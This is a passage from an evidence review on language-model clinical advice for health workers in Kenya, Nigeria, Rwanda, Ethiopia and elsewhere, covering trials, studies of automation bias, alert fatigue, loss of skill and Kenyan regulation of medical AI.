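Outside reactions have been mixed. Three months before the trial came out, Okumu (2026), a surgeon at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi, warned in *Africa’s AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully* against celebrating too early. He noted that the press had picked up the fall in errors reported by OpenAI and Penda, while two studies of the same tool had given different results. The trial largely supports his caution. He later told WNYC that even approved AI can cause harm and that "oversight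 has to stay active". This matters even more for a tool that Kenya's medical device regulator considered outside its remit. Jonathan Chen, a Stanford physician who took no part in the trial, praised it for going beyond simulated cases, but expects larger gains from AI that lets clinics see more patients.

Agweyu and colleagues decided against extending the trial because they would have needed more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in hospital admissions and deaths. A smaller trial might be enough if it enrolled only patients at higher risk, such as young infants and people with abnormal vital signs. If treatment failed in 10% of these patients, the formula used above gives about 6,700 patients to detect a one-quarter reduction in that rate, which is fewer than this trial enrolled.

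## Language models for community health workers in Nigeria, Rwanda and Ethiopia

The AI Consult trial in Nairobi tested a language model with clinical officers. Many CHWs, who have far less training, already use such models. In a mapping updated in April 2026, Miller (2025) counted 38 programmes in low- and middle-income countries that give CHWs some form of AI. Twenty-two of them use language models or other generative AI. No randomised trial had evaluated any of these 22, and for 15 of them the only evidence came from organisations' own reports. Miller credits one programme, Guatemala's safe+natal, with trial evidence for its AI, but the Tecpán trial described earlier tested fixed rules.

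Most of the 38 programmes are small. Miller moved 12 of them from "active scaling" to "active pilot" after comparing their claims with where they operated. Some worked in a single district.

The Community Health Impact Coalition, which campaigns for CHW pay, surveyed just over 200 CHWs in 12 countries. Last Mile Health, a non-profit that trains and supports CHWs, reports that 80% used AI tools in their daily work. Half had received very brief training or none, and one in six did not feel confident about when to question or override the advice. Last Mile Health does not describe how the coalition chose its respondents. An average of about 17 people per country is too few to represent a national workforce, and an online survey would tend to reach people who are comfortable with apps, so the share of all CHWs who use AI could be much lower than 80%.

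Last Mile Health also does not report how many workers had their employer's approval, which matters because a supervisor cannot check advice she does not know about. The nearest evidence is a survey of 28 non-governmental organisations (NGOs) by O'Donovan, Ballard and colleagues (2026), in *Governance, scale, and integration*. Co-author Miller reports that 48% of the AI initiatives under way had government approval but were led by NGOs or private bodies, while 19% had no government involvement. These figures cover official projects and leave out workers who use chatbots on their own phones.

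### Second opinions in Kano

Abaluck and colleagues examined how a language model's advice affects health workers' decisions at two private clinics in Kano, northern Nigeria. The workers were community health extension workers. They have a three-year diploma, which is much more training than most community health workers get, but in rural public clinics they may be the only people who treat patients.

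Each of 660 patients first saw one of 21 health workers, who wrote a plan with a diagnosis, tests and prescriptions. The worker sent the plan to the model through the electronic record, read the feedback and could then revise the plan. A physician independently examined the same patient and provided the treatment. The workers told patients nothing about their diagnosis, so the model could not affect anyone's care.

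Research staff then offered tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, unless the physician had already ordered them. Finally, the physician rated the worker's original and revised plans without being told which was which. A software error had put the original plan first in the early weeks, so the analysis of these ratings covers only the 491 later visits.

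The workers changed prescriptions for 54% of patients, diagnoses for 41% and tests for 33%. They said the model helped them provide better care in 95% of visits. The on-site physicians saw little improvement. They found a fault in 64% of the original plans, and the advice lowered that share by 0.9 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The share of plans that lacked a needed medicine fell 2.5 points from 38%, but the number of tests the physicians considered useless rose by about a quarter.

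### Why the reviewers disagreed

Academic physicians from a university and a teaching hospital in Kano also reviewed the plans for 59 of the patients and saw a clear improvement. The researchers had picked these patients because the on-site physician had judged the original plan very harmful or had rated the two versions very differently. The 59 are not typical, but both groups of physicians judged the same plans.

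| Share of plans with | Academic reviewers: original plan | Change with advice | On-site physicians: original plan | Change with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any error | 63% | −15.8 points | 93% | −3.6 points |
| Risk of short-term harm | 50% | −12.5 points | 91% | −5.0 points |
| Risk of long-term harm | 20% | −8.4 points | 47% | −6.5 points |

None of the changes the on-site physicians saw was statistically significant. But the two groups' estimates of long-term harm are close, and with 59 patients the gap on the other two rows is also uncertain. The groups disagreed most clearly when they chose directly between the versions. The academics judged the revised plan less harmful far more often than the original, while the on-site physicians leaned slightly towards the original.

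Abaluck and colleagues trace much of the difference to patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The model prompted workers to act on this, and the academics gave more credit for it than the on-site physicians did. The academics may have better understood the long-term risks, while the on-site physicians, who had met the patients, may have thought that someone who came in with a fever would not take blood pressure pills for years. Both views are reasonable, and nobody followed up with the patients to see which was right.

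Missing facts cannot be the whole explanation, because the academics also had the on-site physician's notes and all the test results. The panels that judged AI Consult had no second examination for comparison. Raters also tend to prefer text written with a language model's help. Moosa, Malumi and colleagues (2025) had 36 Nigerian doctors, nurses and CHWs answer health questions with and without ChatGPT, and both clinicians and patients rated the assisted answers higher.

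### Fewer malaria tests, more of the others

The laboratory results do not depend on anyone's opinion of a plan.

| | Patients with the condition | Tested in the original plan | Tested in the revised plan | Tested by the physician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 2.6% | 54.4% | 50.4% | 24.0% |
| Urinary tract infection | 4.2% | 7.6% | 11.6% | 4.0% |
| Anaemia | 10.9% | 9.1% | 14.5% | 4.5% |

Workers ordered far too many malaria tests for the dry season, when the disease is rare, and the model's advice reduced the number slightly. The advice also led them to add tests for the other two conditions, but mostly for patients who tested negative. Only one of the 27 added anaemia tests was positive (3.7%), compared with 10.9% in the study's broad screening, so workers would have done better by adding tests at random. One of the 15 added urine tests was positive. At 50 cents each, the added tests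 might still be worth the money, but they hardly changed the number of patients whose condition the workers missed.

One of the malaria tests that workers removed would have been positive. The model had advised the worker to confirm a positive result before starting treatment, but the worker deleted the test and left the malaria drug in the plan. The advice was sound, so a reviewer who checked only the model's answers would have found no problem.

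### Which advice the workers followed

The model made 3.8 recommendations per patient, although it was instructed to be concise. Abaluck and colleagues used another language model, GPT-5, to judge whether each recommendation would move the worker's plan closer to the physician's or further away. About 53% would have moved it closer and 35% further away, and the rest were unclear. The share of recommendations that workers followed is a measure of how well they filtered the advice.

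| Recommendations about | Followed, if closer to the physician's plan | Followed, if further away |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 52% | 35% |
| Laboratory tests | 48% | 45% |
| Advice to the patient | 34% | 11% |
| History and examination | 24% | 23% |
| All | 37% | 34% |

Abaluck and colleagues conclude that the workers were only slightly better than chance at choosing good advice. The overall figure in the bottom row supports this, but the workers filtered advice about prescriptions fairly well and advice about tests hardly at all. The overall figure looks worse partly because workers seldom acted on suggestions about the history and examination, most of which were good. Acting on those suggestions might have meant going back to the patient with more questions.

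The physician's plan is an imperfect standard, since the physicians failed to test most of the patients who had anaemia or a urinary infection. It is still a better guide to the workers' judgement than their own error reports. The workers recorded an error by the model in only 0.5% of visits, yet 56% of those who answered the exit survey agreed that it had made errors. They had to write an explanation for any error they reported, which probably discouraged reporting.

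Poor information from the workers accounts for some of the bad advice. When the researchers reran the model with the physician's history and examination findings instead of the worker's, its advice about tests improved. But it still made more than one recommendation per patient that would have moved the plan further from the physician's.

The Kano study did not test whether the model improved workers' choice of whom to refer to a physician, which is the decision that matters most in a village. Workers said they would normally have referred 77% of these patients. They also knew when they wrote the first plan that they would get feedback and that no patient's treatment depended on what they wrote, so they may have taken less care than usual.

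### Written answers in Rwanda

Rwanda has about 60,000 CHWs, who treat a short list of common illnesses and refer other patients. For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (2026), Rutunda, Williams and colleagues asked 101 CHWs to record clinical questions based on typical patients. Five language models answered the questions, and so did Rwandan general practitioners and senior nurses. Expert raters then scored the answers to a sample of 506 questions from 1 to 5 on each of 11 criteria.

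All five models scored higher than the clinicians in English. Gemini-2 averaged 4.56, which was 0.83 points higher than the general practitioners, and GPT-4o averaged 4.53. Scores fell by about 0.15 points in Kinyarwanda, the language the CHWs used, but four of the models still scored higher than the clinicians. The fifth, Meditron-70B, produced nothing usable. A model's answer cost less than half a cent, compared with $5.43 for a general practitioner's and $3.80 for a nurse's.

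The clinicians scored lower in large part because their answers were brief. The general practitioners scored 4.02 for leaving out irrelevant material but only 3.38 for including everything important. A short answer may be enough for a CHW who has three medicines and needs to know whether to refer a patient, but nobody tested which answers the CHWs could act on. In Kano, 44% of the workers found the model's advice too long and wordy.

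The questions were also better than a working service would receive. The CHWs had a day's training in describing cases completely, and nurses then discarded 21% of the recordings because they were incomplete, inaudible or badly structured. A helpline would have to handle those calls too, by asking the worker for the missing information, but the models in the study answered each question once and could not ask follow-up questions.

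### A voice line, a silent trial and a call centre

The three countries have chosen different ways to deliver a model's advice to the worker, so the human check happens at different points.

| | Nigeria: voice line | Rwanda: silent trial | Ethiopia: call centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker's training | Three-year diploma | National CHW course and at least three months' practice | One year |
| Who gets the model's answer | The worker | Researchers and a panel of doctors | A call-centre agent |
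| Who can correct it | The worker, then an expert later the same day | Nobody needs to, as it affects no patient | The agent, before advising the worker |

In Nigeria, PATH and the social enterprise Viamo run a toll-free line that works on even the most basic phones. A health worker describes the case and hears the model's answer. PATH's *New trial in Nigeria evaluates voice-based hotline* (2025) describes a trial with 100 community health extension workers in Kano and Oyo states and about 3,000 patient visits. Medical experts were to read the transcripts within the hour. If an answer was unsafe, an expert would phone the worker with the right information, and the worker would try to reach the patient.

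This safeguard is sensible, but a patient could go home with the wrong medicine within an hour. It also limits what the trial can show. PATH's *CHEWA* (2025), the study's protocol, presents the line as a way to give advice whether or not a physician is available, but in the trial experts are available all day to catch mistakes. If the trial finds few injuries, that result will apply to the line and the experts together, and a health ministry that adopted only the line could not rely on it.

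Few ministries could afford to have experts check every answer. Rutunda and colleagues paid their raters $9.17 per assessment. They calculate that if each Rwandan CHW asked one question per working day, checking all the answers would cost more than $13 million a year even at a tenth of that rate. A ministry could check a random 1% at the full rate for about $1.4 million a year. That would give a good estimate of how often the model is wrong, but it would do almost nothing for individual patients. If 4% of answers were unsafe, as among the red alerts in Nairobi, reviewers would see only about 6,000 of the roughly 600,000 unsafe answers each year.

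Software might do some of the checking. *Human Evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* compared five language models with six clinicians as judges of answers to Rwandan community health workers. The best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, matched the clinicians on only four of the 11 criteria, and performance was considerably worse in Kinyarwanda. GPT-5 judged too harshly and Gemini 2.5 Pro too leniently. Newer models may do better than these 2025 ones, but somebody would have to repeat the comparison in the local language before relying on them.

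In Ethiopia, call-centre agents use the model on behalf of health extension workers. Last Mile Health and the health ministry set up ten call centres in 2024 for these workers, each of whom looks after 2,500 to 3,000 people. According to *AI to the rescue* (Sieger, 2025), the centres gave different advice in different districts, so Last Mile Health added HEP Assist, an AI tool built around the ministry's guidelines, to make the advice consistent. The agent types the case into HEP Assist and then advises the worker by phone.

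An agent can ask a follow-up question, notice that an answer makes no sense and leave out a bad suggestion. How well agents do this depends on their training, which neither Sieger nor Last Mile Health describes beyond calling them clinical supervisors or highly skilled workers. An agent who reads answers off a screen while a worker waits on the line is as prone to automation bias as anyone else. The worker may also find it harder to question a supervisor on the phone than a chatbot.

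By March 2026, more than 650 workers had used the service for over 6,700 consultations. Last Mile Health reports a "90% resolution rate", where "resolved" means that the worker got the guidance she asked for. The rate does not measure whether the guidance was right or whether the patient recovered. Last Mile Health says the service began because workers managed only about a third of cases correctly. Repeating that measurement among callers would be far more informative than the resolution rate.

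Last Mile Health now plans to give at least 1,800 workers direct access to HEP Assist, so that they no longer need an agent. This would be faster and cheaper, but it would remove the only person who sees the model's answer before the worker does. To judge the risk, reviewers could use records of past calls to compare what the model suggested with what the agent told the worker, and count how often the agent stopped a harmful suggestion. If agents almost never had to, the case for direct access would be much stronger.

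As in Andhra Pradesh, workers also need medicines to act on good advice. Vota (2026) points out in *Community Health Workers Are Right to Distrust Artificial Intelligence Solutions* that a worker who correctly diagnoses pneumonia but has no amoxicillin has not helped the child.

### What a silent trial can measure

In Rwanda's trial, the community health workers (CHWs) do not see the model's output. In *Assessing the potential utility of large language models*, Menon, Shimelash and colleagues (2025) planned to have 100 CHWs record 800 consultations on their phones. Software transcribes each recording and translates it into English, and GPT-4 produces a referral decision, five possible diagnoses and a treatment plan. Panels of three general practitioners read the transcript and decide whether the patient needed referral. The main outcome is how often the worker and the model each agree with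 the panel. The workers' training for the study covers consent and recording, because they do not have to judge the model's advice.

In *New study examines how generative AI can assist community health workers* (2025), PATH promised results for September 2025. Its project page, *Large language models for health equity*, lists protocols and launch notices for the Rwandan and Nigerian trials but no results for either.

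If the workers are right about referral in 73% of the 800 consultations, the rate the researchers assumed, and the model is right in 90%, the results might look like this.

| | Worker right | Worker wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 540 | 180 |
| Model wrong | 44 | 36 |

A silent trial can fill in this table without exposing patients to the model's mistakes. It can also show how many extra people the model would send to health centres, and whether it performs worse for children or in one of the two districts. From the table, a manager can work out the limits of what the worker and the model could achieve together. Workers would make 720 correct decisions if they always copied the model, and 764 if they always knew whether to trust the model or their own judgement.

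The table cannot show where real workers' accuracy would fall between these limits. If they switched to the model's answer at the same rates as the Kano workers followed advice, they would correct 37% of the 180 mistakes and make 34% of the 44 good decisions wrong. About 636 decisions, or 79%, would then be right, so a model with 90% accuracy would have raised the workers' accuracy by six points. A silent trial also can't show whether workers would stop reading the advice after a month, or ask fewer questions because they expected to rely on the model.

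The table is also limited because the model and the panel both work from the transcript, which leaves out anything the worker saw but did not mention, such as swollen legs, and anything she did not ask about. The model and the panel could therefore agree and both be wrong. Menon and colleagues partly address this by having the panel judge each referral again with reports of how the patient was on day 5 or day 14. Having an independent clinician examine even 100 of the patients, as in Kano, would be a stronger check.

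The trial also excludes emergencies, where a missed referral does the most harm. Although workers don't see the model's output, they know they are being recorded, so they may be more thorough than usual. The researchers plan to ask them about this.

Before workers use the model with patients, PATH could play them some of the recorded consultations, show them the model's answers, including the wrong ones, and ask whether they would refer each patient. This would show how many of the model's mistakes the workers catch, and it would take little more than their time because the panel has already judged every case.

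## Experiments on over-reliance, ignored alerts and training

In a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, a computer scientist at the Lahore University of Management Sciences, and his colleagues planted mistakes in a model's output to test whether doctors would catch them. All the doctors had taken a course on how to use language models and judge their output.

### Planted mistakes in Pakistan

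*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which 44 doctors each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult ordinary reference material and GPT-4o's recommendations. Half the doctors got sound recommendations, while the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know which group a doctor was in scored the answers on the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the next steps.

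An earlier trial by Qazi's team, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, used sound advice and compared doctors who had GPT-4o with doctors who had only conventional resources.

| | Trial with planted errors | Trial with sound advice |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | June–August 2025 | December 2024–May 2025 |
| Doctors who took part | 44 | 58 |
| AI training | 20 hours | 20 hours |
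| Average score | 84.9% with sound advice, 73.3% with errors in half the cases | 71.4% with GPT-4o, 42.6% without |
| Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) | 14.0 points lower with errors (8.3 to 19.7) | 27.5 points higher with GPT-4o (22.8 to 32.2) |

In the first trial, the doctors' leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the group given sound advice and 76.1% in the group given advice with planted errors. These averages understate the effect of wrong advice, because only three of the second group's six cases contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the share of correct diagnoses would have dropped from about 90% to about 62% when the advice was wrong. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, so the drop was probably larger among those who read the bad advice.

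### What the trials show about training

Doctors in this trial were still quite vulnerable to wrong advice after 20 hours of AI-literacy training, so a health service shouldn't rely on a course as its only safeguard. Ashoo (2026), in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, concludes that the training made no difference to automation bias, but the trial can't show that because every doctor in it was trained. Untrained doctors might have lost the same 14 points, or 30.

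Advisory Board (2024) reports another trial, in the United States, in which doctors with no explicit training in ChatGPT scored 76% with it and 74% without it. The trained doctors in Pakistan gained 27.5 points, but they started from 43%, so they had far more room to improve. The two trials also differ in too many other ways to credit the course with the larger gain.

Doctors in both countries left good AI advice unused. In the American trial, ChatGPT alone scored 90%, 14 points more than the doctors who could use it. In Pakistan, the model alone scored 11.5 points more than the doctors who used it. But LUMS, Qazi's university, reports that doctors in the Pakistani trial outperformed the model in 31% of cases. Qazi says these cases involved red flags and context that the model seems to have missed.

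The trial with planted errors also had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether wrong advice is worse than none. The two Pakistani trials together allow a rough guess. Wrong advice lowered scores by about 28 points per affected case compared with sound advice (twice the adjusted 14), and sound advice raised them by 27.5 points compared with no AI. On those figures, doctors with wrong advice did about as well as doctors with no advice. This comparison is shaky because the doctors differed and the scores with sound advice were 13 points apart in the two trials.

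Working conditions would probably make things worse. In the trial with sound advice, doctors spent about ten minutes on each written case, with or without the model. That is nearly as long as a whole consultation at Penda, where the clinician also has to examine the patient. Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the registration of the other trial, lists fatigue on long shifts among the likely causes of over-reliance, but a 75-minute session hardly tests that.

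### When the software withholds its advice

An experiment in the United States first measured clinicians without AI. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 hospital clinicians to treat patients with acute respiratory failure from written records. The condition can come from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of them. Each cause has its own treatment, so clinicians had to make three decisions per patient.

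The clinicians worked through three cases unaided and then six with a model that scored each possible cause from 0 to 100. Half of them, chosen at random, saw every score. For the other half, the software replaced the wrong scores with the message "the model defers to you". This is selective prediction, in which a system withholds advice that is likely to mislead. The table covers only the decisions for which the model's score was wrong or withheld.

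| | No AI | All scores shown | Selective prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Missed treatments, among patients who needed them | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unnecessary treatments, among patients who did not need them | 40% | 55% | 41% |

These clinicians therefore did 12 points worse with wrong advice than they did unaided. Unaided, they would leave 31 of every 100 patients who need antibiotics untreated, and give antibiotics to 40 of every 100 who don't need them. With wrong scores, those numbers rise to 41 and 55. With the scores withheld, they are 42 and 41. Withholding the scores prevents nearly all the extra unnecessary treatment but none of the extra missed treatment, and missing a pneumonia is usually the worse mistake.

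When the model withholds a score and leaves the judgement to the clinician, the clinician may take this to mean that the cause is unlikely. Everyone in this group had to tick a box confirming that a withheld score made a cause neither more nor less likely, but that is weak evidence that they understood. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the causes still displayed came to mind more easily than the hidden ones.

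Some of the rise in missed treatments may be unrelated to AI, because every clinician did the unaided cases first and haste or boredom could have led to more misses in the later ones. The rise was about the same in both groups, which is consistent with this explanation. A third group that worked without AI throughout would have shown whether it was correct. The case for withholding is also a little weaker than the paper's title suggests, because the paper tests each group's accuracy against the unaided cases but does not test the difference between the groups (55% against 50%).

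The researchers also gave the software an advantage it would not have in a clinic by using the correct diagnoses to decide which scores to hide. For realism, they hid a few correct scores too (about 11% of those hidden). In a clinic, the software would have to rely on an estimate of its own uncertainty, so wrong scores with low estimated uncertainty would stay on the screen.

When the software withheld scores, missed treatments rose by 13 points among the 181 clinicians who had never used clinical decision support and by 2 points among the 78 who had. The experienced users were also older and more often physicians, so familiarity with the tools may not explain the difference. But most community health workers would resemble the first group. If a village worker's phone showed a score beside "malaria" and a blank beside "pneumonia", she could skip counting the child's breaths. An instruction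 such as "count the breaths again" might work better than a blank, and would be easy to test.

### Clinical experience

Experience seems to protect people from wrong advice, though not reliably. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists in Germany read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

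| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost identically when the software was right, so a manager who checked only routine performance would not know which readers could catch its mistakes. Even the most experienced readers got fewer than half of the cases right when the software was wrong.

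In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, wrong scores lowered accuracy by 10 points among physicians and by 18 among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, the nearest American equivalents of Kenya's clinical officers. The comparison was exploratory, with only 66 people in the second group, and Jabbour and colleagues did not test whether the difference could be due to chance. Ashoo describes another experiment, from September 2026, in which junior clinicians spotted 15.8% of the false statements in medical information from GPT-4o. They did no better when more was at stake for the patient.

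In another study, however, physicians' diagnoses held steady even when a language model gave bad advice with a convincing rationale, while lay people's accuracy fell by about 21%, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. The difficulty of the cases may explain some of the conflict with the Pakistani trial. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to software more when its answer is harder to check. A community health worker with no laboratory and a few weeks of training often has no way to check a diagnosis that a doctor who knows the disease could check from memory.

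### ASHAs and the infallible machine

Chinasa Okolo and colleagues have studied how ASHAs in rural India understand AI. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2026), who summarise this work, report that ASHAs get two to four weeks of training. The first study used interviews and took place before language-model chatbots arrived. The ASHAs knew little about AI and were fairly receptive to it, but they often assumed its output could not be wrong.

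In the second study, Okolo's team showed ASHAs a prototype that predicted jaundice in newborns and displayed the reasons for each prediction. Many workers misread even simple displays. They still wanted explanations, partly because they expected these to increase patients' trust. This is worrying because a display that a worker misreads can make her more confident without helping her notice an error.

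These qualitative studies show how ASHAs think about AI, but they did not measure how often an ASHA follows a wrong result with a real patient. The nearest measurement comes from San Lucas Tolimán, where far better-trained CHWs accepted all of their app's treatment advice, including its mistakes. Sehgal and colleagues also describe a later study in which Wadhwa and colleagues gave ASHAs written cases with messages from a health chatbot. The ASHAs preferred messages told as stories, but stories led them to rely on the chatbot uncritically when a case was ambiguous.

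Sehgal and colleagues worked with 20 experienced ASHAs in Rajasthan to try out a chatbot for practising difficult conversations about family planning. Several ASHAs wanted to play its voice to reluctant relatives, or to ask it clinical questions it was not designed to answer. In Andhra Pradesh, ASHAs had told villagers that a distant doctor was reading the tablet's results. Health workers can therefore give a tool authority that its makers did not intend, and families may find it harder to refuse sterilisation if a machine recommends it.

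### Advice that nobody follows

Experts tend to make the opposite mistake and rely on software too little. Medical Economics reports that about 75% of studies on the subject find "algorithm aversion", a tendency to override software even after being told it is more accurate. It also reports that this tendency is strongest in highly trained people such as physicians. The radiologists who were best at resisting wrong suggestions may therefore belong to the group most likely to reject correct ones.

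Three of the programmes described earlier measured how often health workers in poorer countries disregarded advice.

| Place and users | Amount of advice | Advice not followed |
|---|---|---|
| San Lucas Tolimán, Guatemala: CHWs with a fixed-rule app | Treatment advice at a monthly visit | None, in 217 visits |
| Nairobi, Kenya: clinical officers with a language model | A first-check red alert in about 45 of 100 visits | 23% of red alerts |
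| Kano, Nigeria: community health extension workers with a language model | 3.8 recommendations per patient | About two thirds |

The rate rises with the amount of advice, but three programmes are too few to conclude much. The CHWs had the least clinical training as well as the fewest prompts. In Kano, no patient's treatment depended on the worker's answer. The Nairobi row combines two studies, with the frequency of red alerts taken from the earlier one. A low rate can also be a bad sign, as it was in San Lucas Tolimán.

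The best measurement of the effect of alert volume comes from a rich country. In the New York clinics that Ancker and colleagues studied, each additional reminder per visit made clinicians 30% less likely to accept any given one. If that held exactly, and clinicians accepted 40% of reminders that came alone, the total number of reminders accepted would be as follows.

| Reminders per visit | Share accepted | Accepted per 100 visits |
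|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40 |
| 2 | 28% | 56 |
| 3 | 20% | 59 |
| 4 | 14% | 55 |
| 6 | 7% | 40 |

By this arithmetic, clinicians accept no more reminders when a visit has six than when it has one, and cutting six to three would raise the number they accept by almost half. The gain would be larger if the clinic cut the least useful reminders first. The figures are only a guide, because visits with many reminders usually involve more complicated patients, which may be why clinicians accepted fewer. A health service could test the effect directly by switching off a random half of its low-value alerts for a month.

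It can be hard to tell a doctor who thinks independently from one who ignores the software. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a real-world trial in which doctors' notes were so similar with and without the chatbot that a statistical classifier could barely distinguish them. The researchers take this as compelling evidence that the doctors did not simply adopt the model's assessments, but doctors who never read those assessments would have written the same notes.

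### Loss of skill

A health worker who relies on software for years may also lose the ability to work without it. The main evidence is a 2025 study of colonoscopy at four centres in Poland, a rich country by the standards of the programmes described here. After the centres introduced AI that points out polyps, doctors working without it found adenomas (growths that can become cancer) in 22.4% of patients, down from 28.4% before.

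The study cannot establish that AI caused the decline, although headlines such as eWeek's *Doctors Got Worse at Cancer Screening After Using AI Helpers* treat it as the cause. The study compared different patients before and after AI was introduced, and it included no centres that stayed without AI. Once the software was available, the patients examined without it may also have differed from those examined earlier. And a drop within months could reflect a habit of waiting for the software to flag something, which might soon reverse, more than a lasting loss of skill.

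The risk still matters in practice for clinics with power cuts and bad networks, where nurses regularly have to work without the tablet. The evidence from Nairobi suggests the opposite effect, since Penda's clinicians began to make fewer of the mistakes that trigger red alerts. The results may differ because AI Consult comments after a clinician has made a decision, while the colonoscopy software points out the polyp before the doctor has found it.

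### Remedies, from the best tested to the least

Explanations have had the most testing, and the results are poor. In an earlier American experiment by Jabbour's team, clinicians given biased predictions were right 61.7% of the time, and 63.9% when the software also gave explanations, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. The difference could be due to chance. Columbia DBMI reports that explanations raised lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the model was right, so they are worth having if the model is nearly always right. They do not help people notice when it is wrong. Okolo's ASHAs could not read even simple explanations.

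A large randomised experiment tested withholding doubtful advice, using an ideal version of the software. This reduced unnecessary treatment but did not change the number of missed treatments. The approach might suit a programme that mainly aims to reduce needless antibiotics. On present evidence, it is a poor safeguard for a triage tool, which exists to prevent missed cases.

Feedback can change what clinicians do, and the coaching at Penda probably did. But it encouraged them to respond to alerts and taught them little about when an alert was wrong. Clinicians also can't be relied on to learn this from their patients' progress alone. In the two experiments in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, physicians kept trusting an AI's wrong classifications of patients when the evidence in front of them contradicted those classifications. In one experiment, they failed to notice that a treatment did not work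 at all. To teach clinicians when alerts are wrong, feedback would probably have to include known errors by the software, with someone to go through them.

There is less evidence for having people decide before they see the advice. The workers in Kano wrote a full plan first, and still followed bad advice almost as often as good. They might have done even worse if they had seen the advice at the start, but the study had no such group. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a teaching exercise of this kind for second-year medical students, whose situation is very different from that of a nurse with a full waiting room. Recording a first opinion also lets a supervisor count how often workers changed a right decision to a wrong one after seeing the advice, which is impossible if they see it first.

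The protective effect of AI training is the hardest to judge from these studies. *Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence* found that general practitioners and internists scored higher on test cases after a course, but they also had AI to help them by then, so the gain may have come from the AI. The participants were also volunteers who finished the course. A direct test would give wrong AI advice to trained and untrained people and compare how much each group's scores fell. If scores varied as much as in Qazi's trial, about 240 doctors, half of them trained, would be enough to show whether a course halves the 14-point loss. The design would be the same for clinical officers or CHWs, but the number needed might differ.

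## Who answers for the decision: regulators, employers and health workers

Kenya's medical device regulator, the Pharmacy and Poisons Board (PPB), decided that AI Consult fell outside its remit, so Agweyu and colleagues did not apply for its permission to test the software on patients. Their paper gives no reason for the PPB's decision, but states that the treating clinicians kept full responsibility for how they managed their patients.

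The trial did have other oversight. An ethics committee, two counties and Kenya's national research commission approved it. An independent safety board could recommend stopping it, and researchers reported every death and hospital admission within 48 hours. But these safeguards covered only the trial, and Penda also uses the software outside it. No regulator had to approve the threshold between a yellow and a red alert, which is a set of definitions in a prompt. The prompt is public, but clinical officers who disagree with the definitions can't change them.

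### Who controls each part of AI Consult

| What can go wrong | Who is best placed to prevent it |
|---|---|
| The model misses a danger or gives bad advice | OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o |
| The software grades a serious danger yellow instead of red | Penda, which sets the definitions |
| An alert arrives late or never appears | EasyClinic, which supplies the record system, and Penda |
| The clinic has no time, test or drug to act on the alert | Penda |
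| The clinician rejects good advice or follows bad advice | The clinical officer |

A clinician with full responsibility may have to answer for all five. For example, anyone who blamed the clinician for ignoring the red alerts when an infant died during Penda's induction period might be blaming them for a display fault.

### Kenya's rules in 2026

The PPB may since have widened its remit. The Star (2026) reported in April 2026 that the board had just published a guideline on medical device software, which until then had come only under general device rules. *Kenya tightens oversight of medical device software* (Ouma, 2026) described the guideline as a draft that same month, and *Kenya Pushes Clinical-Level Oversight for AI Tools in Healthcare* (Ngugi, 2026) reported in May that the board was still drafting it. Yet slides from IMDRF (2025), an international forum of device regulators, had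 listed it as new in September 2025. It is therefore unclear whether the guideline is binding yet. None of these sources mentions a new decision on AI Consult, but Ngugi lists software that helps clinicians make medical decisions among the software covered, and AI Consult fits that description well.

According to Ouma, manufacturers would have to supply clinical evidence, document each version and report to the board every year. The board could ask, for example, how many serious dangers the software had graded yellow. Requiring approval could also slow fixes. Penda rewrote its prompt after the launch to remove alerts that clinicians could not act on, and those alerts would have stayed on the screen longer if each change had needed permission. None of the requirements Ouma lists concerns training for the people who use the software.

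The *Digital Health Act* (2023), as published by Kenya Law, puts some responsibility on clinics. Anyone who provides an e-health service, which includes electronic health records and care by mobile phone, must be a licensed provider or facility and must ensure "the highest possible quality of care". That duty seems to fall on Penda as well as its clinicians. A new Digital Health Agency is to certify digital health products. But the Act's sections on e-health services do not mention AI, decision support or CHWs, and do not require staff training. According to a notice from Kenya's Ministry of Health (2024), the Act leaves the details on e-health applications and medical devices to later regulations.

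Kenya's draft AI law would require developers and the organisations that deploy their systems to assess the risks beforehand and reduce them, including through human oversight. Where a decision may affect safety, "a qualified person" would have to be able to override the system. The bill treats AI in healthcare as high-risk, and its definition of AI is broad enough that it probably covers a regression score like Smart Triage's. The Senate gave the bill a first reading on 2 April 2026, according to Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest, The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026), and it was not yet law when EY's *Kenya publishes Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026) came out on 17 June.

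The bill, as published by the law firm Oraro, does not define "qualified person". The term could mean a doctor, a clinical officer or a CHW with six weeks of training. The bill provides for public AI literacy programmes but does not require employers to train the staff who oversee a system.

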